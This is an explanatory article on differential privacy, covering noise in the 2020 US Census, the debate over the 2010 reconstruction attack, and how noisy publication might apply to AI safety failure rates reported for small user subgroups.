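# Noise in the 2020 Census and the Publication of AI Safety Results for Small Groups under Differential Privacy

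## What are subgroup safety results, and what does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. A publisher who follows it adds random noise of a known typical size to each figure before release. Researchers defined the standard in 2006. Its best-known use is in the 2020 US Census tables, where the errors were largest relative to population for small places and small populations. After years of dispute, the Commerce Department banned noise in all Census Bureau statistics in June 2026.

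People who test AI systems for safety seem to face a similar publishing problem. Some now report how often a system fails for particular groups of users and particular kinds of harm, and finer breakdowns base each number on fewer people. Whether they could publish such numbers with the kind of noise used in the census depends on what the results contain and what differential privacy guarantees.

### Results by group and by hazard

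A safety evaluation gives prompts to an AI system, or samples its conversations with real users, and counts the harmful responses. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), most published evaluations report a single score per system. The paper proposes reporting the gap between language communities as a main result instead.

An evaluator can split the score by hazard category or by subgroup. A hazard category is a class of harmful behaviour or content that the evaluation scores separately. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades each system overall on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, then assesses each hazard separately because different deployments have different hazard profiles. A subgroup is a set of people who share a characteristic such as age, language or disability. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*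 (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "disaggregated evaluation" for testing a system and reporting its performance separately for different groups of people. An evaluator can also combine the two splits, as in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), which sorts 43,050 samples into 14 safety domains, from self-harm to financial crime, and attaches demographic attributes to them.

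In a hypothetical example, a developer reviews one conversation between its assistant and each of 10,000 volunteers, and assigns each harmful response to one of three hazard categories.

| User group | Conversations | Self-harm | Dangerous medical advice | Fraud | All failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensory impairment | 9,200 | 46 | 92 | 46 | 184 | 2.0% |
| Hearing impairment only | 420 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2.4% |
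| Vision impairment only | 340 | 4 | 34 | 3 | 41 | 12.1% |
| Deafblind | 40 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 17.5% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 54 | 137 | 51 | 242 | 2.4% |

The bottom row shows that the assistant fails in about one conversation in forty overall, but for deafblind volunteers it fails in more than one in six. The two worst-served groups barely affect the average because they make up less than 4% of the sample; without them the overall failure rate would be 2.0%. Barocas and colleagues give an extreme example in which a system is right about all 90 people in group A and wrong about all 10 in group B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though it is useless to group B.

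Audits have found gaps of this kind. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Airavata, a regionally specialised model, had a harmful-compliance rate of 8.99% on prompts about mental disability, the highest for any group in any model audited. DeepSeek-R1-7B's highest rate for any group was 0.59%. *DisaBench* (2026) found harmful responses in 37.3% of its cases on vision disabilities and 17.5% of those on neurodivergence and learning disabilities, and the gap appeared in each model tested.

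Sometimes an evaluator can't see the failure without knowing something about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) had judges rate financial and health advice from three leading models, first without and then with a description of the user. With the description, the score for highly vulnerable users dropped from 5 out of 7 to 3. To measure that drop among real users, an evaluator would have to link their conversations to details about their health or finances that they have good reason to keep private.

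Combining characteristics, such as skin tone and gender, makes the groups smaller still. The Gender Shades study, discussed by Barocas and colleagues, found that three commercial programs for classifying gender from faces made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall. The study needed a new image collection because darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one standard collection and 4.4% of another.

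Subgroup tables are still hard to interpret. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ, so a gap alone does not prove unfairness. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) describes small groups as "both hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance." The figure of 17.5% for 40 people is therefore uncertain even before noise is added.

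### How two totals expose one person

Suppose the developer publishes the bottom row of the table, which shows 54 self-harm failures among 10,000 volunteers. A week later one volunteer withdraws, and the developer updates the figure to 53 failures among 9,999. Anyone who knows who withdrew can subtract and learn that this person talked to the assistant about self-harm and that the assistant responded harmfully.

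Neither total is small, so a rule against publishing counts below, say, five would have allowed both. Subtraction can also expose someone when nobody has withdrawn. One table might count failures among all volunteers in a town and another among those under 85. If the town has only one volunteer aged 85 or over, the difference reveals that person's result. The developer can check each new table against its own earlier ones, but not against everything that neighbours, employers and data brokers already know. In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched gender, postcode and birth date in public voter rolls to a medical database stripped of names, and identified the record of the governor of Massachusetts.

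### The definition

Differential privacy deals with the problem by comparing two datasets, one with the volunteer's record and one without it. Such a pair is called neighbouring. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft that the US standards agency NIST issued in final form in March 2025, state the condition as follows. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

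Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, the chance that the developer publishes any given result is nearly the same whether or not any one volunteer took part. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the two chances can differ. They can differ by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

Those factors limit how sure a snoop can become. Suppose δ is zero and a snoop thinks there is a 50% chance that the volunteer's record contains a self-harm failure. After seeing a release with ε = 0.1, the snoop can be at most 52.5% sure. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is above 99.99%. Near and Darais report a consensus that values of ε up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20, where the protection depends heavily on the situation. How to choose ε remains an open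 question.

The second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for outcomes that violate the bound. A procedure that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's entire record can satisfy the definition if δ exceeds 1/n, so publishers set δ far below 1/n. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

Near and Darais stress that differential privacy does not stop inferences that anyone could make without the individual's data. It limits only what a person's participation adds to what others can learn about them. This matters particularly for subgroup results, which are published to show facts about a group. If a noisy table establishes that the assistant often gives deafblind people dangerous medical advice, a reader may conclude that a particular deafblind user has probably received some, even if that user never joined the study.

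The meaning of "neighbouring" also depends on the unit being protected. In the invented study each volunteer has one conversation, so protecting each conversation also protects each person. On a live service, one user may have many conversations. If a user has 30 conversations and the guarantee covers only single conversations at ε = 0.1, the loss for that user's whole history can reach 30 times as much, or ε = 3. Near and Darais treat the choice of unit as in many ways more important than the choice of ε, and recommend the person as the default. A developer can protect each person by keeping at most k conversations per user and discarding the rest, but this requires more noise.

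### Sensitivity and noise

The amount of noise a figure needs depends on its sensitivity, which is the most that one protected unit can change it. A count of failures has a sensitivity of 1 when each volunteer contributes one conversation, and of k when each contributes up to k. One extreme case could change a sum, such as the total money lost to bad financial advice, by any amount. The publisher therefore caps each person's contribution first and uses the cap as the sensitivity.

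The Laplace mechanism, the standard tool for a single count, adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its spread follows from the sensitivity Δ and the chosen ε:

scale = Δ / ε, standard deviation = √2 × scale

The probability density of publishing a value x when the true count is c is proportional to e^(−ε|x − c|/Δ). Adding or removing one person moves c by at most Δ, which changes the exponent by at most ε and the density by a factor of at most e^ε. This satisfies the definition of differential privacy with δ equal to zero.

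For the 7 failures among deafblind volunteers, ε = 1 gives noise with a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The noise stays within 3 of zero 95% of the time, so the developer would most likely publish a count between 4 and 10. At ε = 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. The published count would then fall between −23 and 37 95% of the time, and it would be negative about a quarter of the time.

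The same noise on the 184 failures in the top row would do little harm. Even at ε = 0.1 the published figure would usually fall between 154 and 214, a failure rate of 1.7% to 2.3%. The noise depends on the sensitivity and on ε, and has nothing to do with the size of the count, which is why small groups bear most of the relative error. (How it compares with sampling error, the uncertainty from testing only so many cases, is a separate matter.)

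The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution instead. Near and Darais give its variance, for ε below 1, as

σ² = 2Δ² ln(1.25/δ) / ε²

Gaussian noise is worse for a single count. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, its standard deviation is 48, compared with 14 for Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is better when one person affects many figures, because the two mechanisms measure sensitivity differently. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the changes that one person can make across all the figures, while Gaussian noise depends on the square root of the sum of their squares. If one person can change 100 counts by 1 each, the sensitivity is 100 for Laplace noise and 10 for Gaussian noise. At ε = 0.5 and the same δ, the noise added to each count would then need a standard deviation of about 283 for Laplace and 97 for Gaussian.

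### How the losses add up

Each release about the same people uses up some privacy, and under the simplest rule the values of ε add up. If a developer publishes failures by disability, then by age and then by language, each at ε = 0.5, every volunteer appears in all three tables and the total loss is at most 1.5. Publishers usually set a privacy-loss budget, the total they will allow across all releases, and divide it among them. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021) describes an equal split as typical. Splitting a budget of 1 equally across ten overlapping tables gives each table 0.1, and every count then has the same level of noise that made the deafblind figure unreadable.

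The rule also protects against the subtraction trick. Suppose the developer publishes both self-harm totals, before and after the withdrawal, at ε = 0.5 each. The volunteers who stayed are counted in both, so their total privacy loss is at most 1. The difference between the two noisy totals has a standard deviation of 4, while the true difference is 1, so a snoop learns very little by subtracting them.

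The total privacy loss is much smaller when the groups are disjoint. In the invented table each failure sits in exactly one cell, so one volunteer can affect only one cell count, and the developer can publish all twelve at ε = 1 for a total loss of 1. This greatly helps anyone who wants detailed breakdowns. However, Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023) point out in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* that the rule holds when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, and can fail when they differ by altering one. Correcting a volunteer's entry from "hearing" to "vision" can lower one count and raise another, and with Laplace noise at ε on each the loss can reach 2ε. The bound also doubles if a volunteer can belong to two of the published groups, such as women and deafblind people. *Almost Tight Bounds for Differentially Private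 Densest Subgraph* (2023) states this extension in general form.

Calculations on figures that already carry noise use no more of the privacy budget. A publisher may round the figures, replace negative counts with zero, or adjust the cells to match a total, and the guarantee still holds, provided nobody goes back to the original data. This property is called post-processing. Such changes can still distort the figures, since replacing every negative count with zero pushes small counts upwards on average. The developer can use the same property to calculate failure rates, by publishing a noisy count of failures and a noisy count of conversations, with the budget split between them, and dividing the first by the second. If the group sizes are already public, as they might be in a test with fixed quotas, the developer can use the whole budget for the failure count.

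When there are many releases, adding up their ε values overstates the total privacy loss, so publishers often use another parameter, ρ (rho), as the Census Bureau did in 2020. It comes from a variant that Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, call zero-concentrated differential privacy. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities in the definition, evaluated at the output the procedure produces. Pure differential privacy caps this loss at ε. The variant allows large losses but requires them to be rare, roughly as if the loss followed a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Formally, the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of distance between the two output distributions, must be at most ρα for every α above 1.

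For Gaussian noise the formula is short: ρ = Δ²/2σ². Values of ρ add across releases, just as values of ε do, and a total converts back through

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

One hundred releases at ρ = 0.001 each add up to ρ = 0.1, which at δ = 0.00001 corresponds to an ε of about 2.2. Converting each release to ε first and then adding the results would give nearly 22. An ε derived from ρ means little without its δ, because the same formula gives a different ε for each δ. Near and Darais calculate that ρ = 0.1 corresponds to an ε of 1.45 if δ is 10⁻² and 4.39 if δ is 10⁻²⁰, even though the publisher did the same thing in both cases.

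### Private training and private reporting

In writing about AI, "differential privacy" most often refers to a way of training models rather than a way of publishing results. A model learns through repeated small adjustments that each reduce its error on some training examples. The usual private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), caps each example's influence on an adjustment and adds Gaussian noise to the adjustment before applying it. The finished model therefore reveals little about whether any one example was in the training data.

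Private training can change how well a model serves different groups. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (Hansen, Neerkaje et al., 2022) compares image, text and speech models trained with and without differential privacy. On a collection of celebrity faces, imposing an ε of about 1 under ordinary training widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 0.56 to 0.77. Under a training method that concentrates on the worst-served group, adding privacy shrank the gap from 0.51 to 0.06, but overall accuracy fell from 95% to 87%.

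Noise in a published safety table has no such effect, because it is added after testing and doesn't change the model. It also protects the volunteers whose conversations an evaluator collects and counts, whereas private training protects only the people whose data went into the model. A developer can use either method without the other, and an outside evaluator with no say in how the model was trained can still add noise to the results.

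## Why did the Census Bureau replace its older privacy protection?

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after its staff tried to re-identify people from the tables it had published from the 2010 census. They reported that this attack could correctly re-identify at least 52 million people. Critics answered that guessing would have worked about as well. The two sides disagree about what counts as a disclosure and whose answers the old tables exposed.

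### Title 13 and swapping

Until 1850, US marshals posted each household's census entries in the town square. Congress first protected individual answers in 1879, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022). Title 13 of the US Code now forbids any publication from which a reader could identify "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual". The rule makes no exception for facts that seem harmless, and employees who break it face fines and prison.

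For decades the Bureau relied on suppression. In 1970, for example, it withheld tables that covered fewer than five households. Data users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau came to think that suppression did not protect people well enough. In 1990 it switched to swapping, which it refined for the 2000 and 2010 censuses.

Before counting anything, the Bureau used swapping to exchange the records of selected households with those of households in nearby areas that had the same number of people and the same number of adults. An Asian couple with two children might be swapped with a White couple with two children. Almost every household could be selected, but the chance was higher for those that were easy to recognise, mainly households in blocks with few residents or whose members differed from their neighbours. A block is the smallest census area, and some have a single resident. Swapping preserved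 each block's exact total population and number of adults, but could change its figures for race, sex and detailed age.

The Bureau kept the swap rate secret, along with its definition of "nearby". Swapping works by creating doubt, so a reader who finds one Asian woman in a block's table can't be sure that she lives there. If the reader knew that the Bureau had moved only a few households, most of that doubt would disappear. In a court filing, *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021), John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, described swap rates as among its most tightly guarded secrets. Differential privacy doesn't need this secrecy, because its guarantee holds even when everyone knows how much noise the publisher used.

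The Bureau had never trusted swapping alone to protect individual records. When it released a file of anonymous records from the 2010 census, it included only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Yet it published tables for single blocks with no protection beyond swapping, because it assumed that totals reveal less than records do. Some staff already had doubts, and in January 2010 the chair of the Bureau's disclosure review board warned that 40% of blocks in North Dakota contained only one household. Five years later the Bureau set up a team to test its methods.

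### From tables to named people

The Bureau had published about 150 billion statistics on 309 million people, or almost 500 per person. The team used about 6 billion of them to try to rebuild the records behind the tables. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) describe the method most fully in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* and report results from a refined version of the attack.

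The team first turned the tables into equations. For each block, the unknowns are the numbers of people with each combination of sex, age group, race and ethnicity. The block tables have two sexes, 38 age groups, 63 racial categories and two ethnicities, which makes 9,576 combinations. Every published count is the sum of some of these unknowns, and each unknown must be zero or a positive whole number.

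One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Its tables show three women aged 55 to 59, of whom one is White and two are Black, and no Hispanic residents of any age. Those counts yield three complete records. Commercial equation-solving software can reconstruct the other 13, because only one set of 16 records fits all the tables. That set includes only one man aged 67 to 69, who is White. Anyone who knows that a man of that age lives there can learn the race and ethnicity on his census record.

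The team solved such equations for the whole country. Two of the tables together determine the number of males and females in every age group of every block, so only race, ethnicity and exact age within a group were uncertain. The team also calculated how far two solutions for the same block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one solution. An outsider can do this calculation with public tables and learn which blocks have been reconstructed exactly, apart from any swapping.

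The Bureau checked the rebuilt records against its confidential file. According to Abowd's declaration, 46.5% of the rebuilt records matched on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity, and 71% matched if the age could be wrong by a year. Most of the errors were in age, because the block tables give most adult ages only in groups. When Abowd and colleagues compared age groups instead of exact ages, agreement rose to 92%.

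The rebuilt records had no names, so the team matched them to commercial databases from around 2010 that listed names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. It converted each address to a block and looked for a rebuilt record in that block with the same sex and an age within one year. This produced 138 million "putative" re-identifications, cases where an attacker would think a record belonged to a named person.

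The Bureau then looked up those people in its confidential file. It called a match "confirmed" if the same person appeared there in the same block, with the same sex, race and ethnicity and an age within one year. The Bureau confirmed 52 million matches, or 17% of the population and 38% of the putative matches. Since the attacker already had each person's name, address, sex and age, a confirmed match meant the attacker had correctly inferred their race and ethnicity. Outsiders could not have told which 38% were right without further work, such as contacting a sample of the people.

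Better personal data would make the attack stronger. When the team replaced the commercial data with the names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, confirmed matches rose to 179 million, and 75% of the putative matches were correct. Abowd called this the worst case. This scenario is plausible for a government agency with good records of its own, but less so for a private attacker.

### Would guessing have worked as well?

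Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never measured how many matches would occur by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national population. They then drew 10,000 more combinations of age and sex, looked for each one in every block, and found a match 52.6% of the time. They also assigned everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block, which is correct for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's match rate of 46.5%.

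They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was about three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. Reconstruction should work best in small blocks, where fewer solutions are possible, while matches by chance become more common as blocks grow.

The simulation has two weaknesses. It let one simulated resident match any number of random draws, while the Bureau let each census record match only once. Abowd and colleagues say this inflated the chance rate. The comparison also depends on exact age, which the block tables mostly don't give, so it tests the attack where it was weakest. Ruggles and Van Riper themselves report that in blocks with fewer than ten people, random guessing got age and sex right only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% on age, sex, race and ethnicity.

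Their main point still holds after these corrections. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made it more simply by predicting that everyone has the majority race and ethnicity of their block. Francis called this a "non-attack", because census tables are supposed to let readers learn what a neighbourhood is like. Abowd and colleagues ran the same comparison with the commercial data and found that the majority guess was right slightly more often than the reconstruction. The figure of 52 million is therefore not a valid count of people whom the 2010 tables exposed, since an attacker could have reached the same answer for most of them by looking at their neighbours.

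### People who differ from their neighbours

The Bureau authors replied by comparing tables with and without one person's record, the comparison that differential privacy is based on. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White. That guess would be just as good if the resident had skipped the census, so it doesn't breach anyone's confidentiality.

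Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. Guessing that everyone is White would be right for 90% of the block but wrong for the Asian resident. If that person's record were missing, the tables would show only nine White people. An attacker who correctly infers the Asian resident's race has therefore almost certainly used that person's own answers.

Abowd and colleagues therefore singled out people whose race and ethnicity were not the most common on their block, who shared their sex and age group with no one else there, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. The table shows how often an attacker with the commercial data would be right about these people and about everyone.

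| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Correct for everyone | Correct for the most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Records rebuilt from the 2010 tables | 41.2% | 95.4% |
| The block's most common answer | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| A random guess in the block's proportions | 39.9% | 20.9% |
| The confidential census records themselves | 49.4% | 100% |

Even the confidential records would have given the right answer for only 49.4% of everyone, mainly because many commercial addresses were out of date. The last column excludes that problem by covering only people whom the commercial data placed in the correct block. A stranger using a purchased list would therefore do worse than 95.4%, but a neighbour, landlord or local official who knows where the person lives would not have this problem.

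The exposed group is much smaller than the headline figure. With the commercial data, the attack correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of about 560,000 such people. With census-quality names and addresses, it was right about 2.3 million of the 3.4 million who met the definition. Those 2.3 million are less than 1% of the population, although the definition is strict. Abowd and colleagues also describe 23.8 million people who differed from the majority in blocks with fewer than 100 residents. The rebuilt records were right for these people more than half the time, and at least 32 percentage points more often than a proportional guess.

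This is good evidence that the 2010 protection failed the people swapping was meant to protect. The Bureau had concentrated its swaps in blocks with fewer than ten residents, where under 3% of the population lived. But 44% of Americans were the only person of their sex and exact age in their block, and most of them lived in larger blocks.

### Did swapping have to go?

Other critics questioned whether the attack had recovered real records. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each gives the same record to a different person. This objection is serious for blocks with many possible reconstructions, but it doesn't apply to the 70% of blocks with only one, where all of the most exposed people in the table lived.

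Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, revisited the theorem that had worried the Bureau. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database of n records, each holding a zero or a one. The database's owner answers questions about totals but adds some error to the answers. They proved that an attacker who asks enough questions can rebuild nearly the whole database unless many of the errors are at least roughly the square root of n. For a million records, that means errors of around 1,000.

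Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer correctly note that the theorem covers errors added to answers. If the owner alters the records first, as in swapping, an attacker can rebuild only the altered records. But in 2010 the altered records were close to the originals. Abowd and colleagues found that 96.4% of records in the swapped file matched the unswapped file on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity.

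Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer also called the Bureau's comparison of methods unfair. Swapping had kept the total population and the number of adults exact in more than 6 million blocks, while the Bureau's differentially private version of the 2010 data kept population exact only for whole states. They suggested that swapping might protect people just as well if it didn't have to keep block counts exact either. Abowd's declaration partly supports them. In it, he attributes the failure to the exact block counts and the detail of the tables as well as to too little swapping, and says that keeping counts exact is a choice, not an inherent part of swapping.

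Abowd and colleagues later tested heavier swapping on the 2010 data. When 5% of homes were swapped, 98% of the attack's claimed identifications of the most exposed people were correct, and when 50% were swapped, 76% were still correct. The rate stays high because, after a swap, there is often nobody of the right sex and age at the old address, so the attacker makes no claim about that person, and the remaining claims are mostly true. Under the 2020 method, which added noise through a program called the TopDown Algorithm, the rate fell to 22%, about the same as a proportional guess. They also report that swapping half of all homes made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 method did. These results are strong evidence against swapping as a replacement, though tests of two swap rates can't show how every design would perform.

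### Whether anyone would do it

The experiment showed that an attack was possible, but according to *It’s None of Their Damn Business*, a history of privacy in the US census, there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census asks for little that is sensitive, and that voter rolls and property records often contain the same facts. They doubt that anyone would spend the time and money on an attack.

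Abowd answered that an agency can't take back published tables, so it has to protect them against tools and databases that don't exist yet. He compared this to fixing a known weakness in a computer system before a break-in. He and his co-authors also argue that similar methods could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted, whether a couple is of the same sex or whether a home has more occupants than its lease allows. This is plausible because the 2010 tables also covered households, but the team rebuilt only sex, age, race and ethnicity, so it did not test this claim.

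Much of this argument didn't matter to the Bureau, because Title 13 forbids identifiable publication whether or not anyone exploits it. The results for the most exposed people are hard to reconcile with that duty. A publisher with no such law has to decide whether the threat justifies making its figures less accurate. A large number of successful matches, such as the 52 million, is poor evidence for that decision. The publisher needs to know how much more often an attacker would be right about a person because that person's record is in the data, especially if the person is unusual for the group. It also needs to know whether the attacker would learn anything that could hurt them. If the increase in the attacker's accuracy is close to zero, or the fact is already public, noise makes the figures less accurate and protects almost nobody.

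## How was noise added to the 2020 Census tables?

The Census Bureau decided in 2017 to stop using swapping. For the main tables, it instead used the TopDown Algorithm, which counts the people in the confidential records in many overlapping ways and adds random noise to the counts. The algorithm then looks for whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts and have consistent totals. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes its first use, in the redistricting data of August 2021, which states use to draw voting districts.

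### From records to counts

Apart from location, the redistricting data record four facts about each person: their race, whether they are Hispanic, whether they are 18 or over, and whether they live in an ordinary household or in one of seven kinds of group quarters, such as a prison, nursing home or student dormitory. Race has 63 categories because people can choose one or more of six races. The four facts allow 63 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 2,016 combinations.

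The program turns the records for each area into a histogram, a list of 2,016 counts, one for each combination of characteristics. This step hides nothing, because anyone with a block's histogram could reconstruct its residents' records.

Most of the counts are zero. According to Abowd and Hawes, the average block with living quarters had 56 people in 2020. Even if each person fell in a different cell, 1,960 of the block's 2,016 cells would be empty. The 5.9 million blocks where people could live have almost 12 billion cells in total.

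Every other figure in the population tables is a sum of these cells, so if the Bureau had added noise only to the cells, the noise would have built up in the sums. The program therefore also counts each area's residents in up to ten coarser ways, such as the total population, the population by race and the number of adults, and adds separate noise to each count. Including the detailed cells, a single county has 2,603 noisy counts. The program does the same for the nation, states, tracts (neighbourhoods of a few thousand people), block groups and blocks.

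### The noise

The Census Bureau drew the noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The probability of adding x to a count is proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²), where σ is very nearly the standard deviation. Earlier versions of the program used a whole-number form of Laplace noise. The Bureau switched after it found in tests that Gaussian noise gave more accurate tables for a comparable privacy budget, partly because very large errors are rarer.

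The algorithm treats two datasets as neighbouring if they differ by one altered record, with the number of people in each state unchanged. An altered record can change two cells by 1 each, so the squared sensitivity of each set of counts is 2. The formula ρ = Δ²/2σ² then becomes σ² = 1/ρ. Each set of counts receives only part of the budget, which gives

σ² = 1 / (ρ × share for the geographic level × share for the set of counts)

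The Bureau set ρ to 2.56 for the tables about people. It allocated 10.9% of this to counties, and 76.3% of the county share to total population. Each county's total therefore had a ρ of 0.213, which gave its noise a variance of 4.7 and a standard deviation of about 2.2 people. Adding up the county's 2,016 noisy cells instead would have given a standard deviation of about 200.

### Fitting from the nation down

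The Bureau's existing software makes tables from individual records, so the algorithm had to produce a file of artificial records. Counts from such a file must be whole numbers of zero or more, and a total must be the same in every table. The noisy measurements meet neither condition, so the algorithm adjusts them.

It begins with the nation, and looks for the non-negative histogram that minimises

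Σ (fitted count − noisy count)² / σ²

Dividing by the variance gives more weight to the more precise measurements. A second calculation rounds the results to whole numbers while preserving the totals. The program then keeps the national histogram fixed and fits the state histograms so that each of the 2,016 cells, summed across all states, equals its national value. County values must likewise add up to their state's values, and so on down to blocks.

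Suppose the program has already set a county's count of people of a certain kind at 100, and the county has three tracts. The noisy counts for the tracts are 64, 41 and −2, with equal variance. The closest non-negative numbers that add up to 100 are 61.5, 38.5 and 0, which the program might round to 62, 38 and 0. This raises the negative count to zero and lowers the other two so that the total is 100.

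Working downwards also limits the noise in totals for large areas. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, an agency measures only total population, with a budget of ρ = ½. If it uses the whole budget on blocks, each block total has a variance of 1, but the national total is the sum of 5,892,698 noisy numbers and has a standard deviation of about 2,400. If the agency splits the budget equally among six levels, every total from the block to the nation has a variance of 6, or a standard deviation of about 2.4. This makes block totals less accurate but improves the totals for areas of more than six blocks.

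### Why empty cells gain people

Ruling out negative counts introduces a bias. Suppose a publisher adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 to an empty cell and replaces any negative result with zero. Half the time the noisy result is negative, so the published count is zero, which is correct. The other half of the time the result is positive, by 1 on average. The cell therefore gains 0.5 of a person on average, and 1,000 empty cells gain about 500 people in total.

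Suppose these cells belong to a county of 10,000 people, with 1,000 in each of ten other cells. If the county's total has to stay at 10,000, the ten large cells must lose about 50 people each to offset the extra 500. The noise was equally likely to raise or lower any cell, but the published table has too many people in the rare categories and too few in the common ones.

This is a simplified model of the real algorithm, which uses Gaussian noise, combines several measurements of the same people and does more than replace negative numbers with zero. The least-squares fit makes the bias much smaller, though it has the same direction. In the same example, the fit would subtract about 2.9 from every noisy count and set any resulting negative counts to zero. The empty cells would then gain only about 29 people in total, and each large cell would lose about three.

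The Bureau reduced this bias further by fitting in stages. At most levels, the program first sets the total population of each area, then fits the detailed cells to that total. Few areas have a total close to zero, so the ban on negative numbers rarely affects the first stage. Some bias remains, and in tests on 2010 data the smallest blocks came out slightly too large and the largest blocks too small. Abowd and colleagues point out that any method has this problem if it can turn a zero into a positive count but never into a negative one. That includes swapping, although the Bureau never published how large swapping's errors were.

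The noisy measurements don't have this bias. They are the counts for every area that the algorithm used, after the noise was added and before the fitting. Some are negative, and the counts for a county's tracts may not add up to the count for the county. But the errors average zero and have a known variance, so an analyst can calculate a margin of error, which is much harder for the finished tables. The Bureau released the noisy measurement files for 2020 in June 2023, after researchers pressed for them. Releasing them used no more of the privacy-loss budget, since the finished tables were only a post-processed version of them.

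### The geographic spine

The algorithm measures areas that nest inside one another. The nation divides into states, states into counties, counties into tracts, tracts into block groups and block groups into blocks. The Bureau calls this hierarchy the geographic spine. Many areas, including many towns, school districts and American Indian reservations, aren't on the spine, so the Bureau has to calculate their figures by adding and subtracting the figures for areas that are.

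*Geographic Spines in the 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (Cumings-Menon, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) defines an area's distance from the spine as the smallest number of pieces that must be added or subtracted to build it. If a town consists of 18 of the 20 blocks in a block group, the Bureau can take the whole block group and subtract two blocks, so the distance is three. Each piece has its own noise, so if the errors were independent and equally large, a town built from 25 pieces would have five times the typical error of an area measured directly. Accuracy does tend to fall as the distance grows, but this calculation is only a rough guide because the fitting makes errors partly cancel.

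Tribal areas were often far from the spine. The Navajo Nation, for example, covers parts of many counties in Arizona, New Mexico and Utah. The Bureau therefore divided each state with such areas into two branches, one for all its legally defined American Indian, Alaska Native and Native Hawaiian areas and one for everywhere else. It split counties, tracts and block groups wherever they crossed the boundary. Thirty-seven states were divided this way, so the algorithm worked with 88 areas at the state level (50 states, the District of Columbia and 37 additional branches).

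With the new branch, the Bureau measured each state's tribal areas directly as a group. In a state with several reservations, it still had to build each one from smaller pieces, though more of those pieces now followed the reservation's borders. The branch left out the statistical areas that the Bureau uses for tribes without a reservation, including state-designated areas.

To make the data for towns more accurate, the Bureau regrouped blocks into custom block groups that followed town boundaries more closely. It also separated blocks with group quarters from their surroundings, since a prison or dormitory has a very different population from the houses next to it. Inside the program, about 410,000 custom block groups replaced the roughly 240,000 official ones. The published tables still use the official block groups, many of which were now off the spine. Choosing a spine that makes some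 areas more accurate makes others less accurate.

### What the Bureau published exactly

A few counts received no noise. The Bureau calls them invariants, and there were three kinds:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number of occupied group quarters of each type in each block

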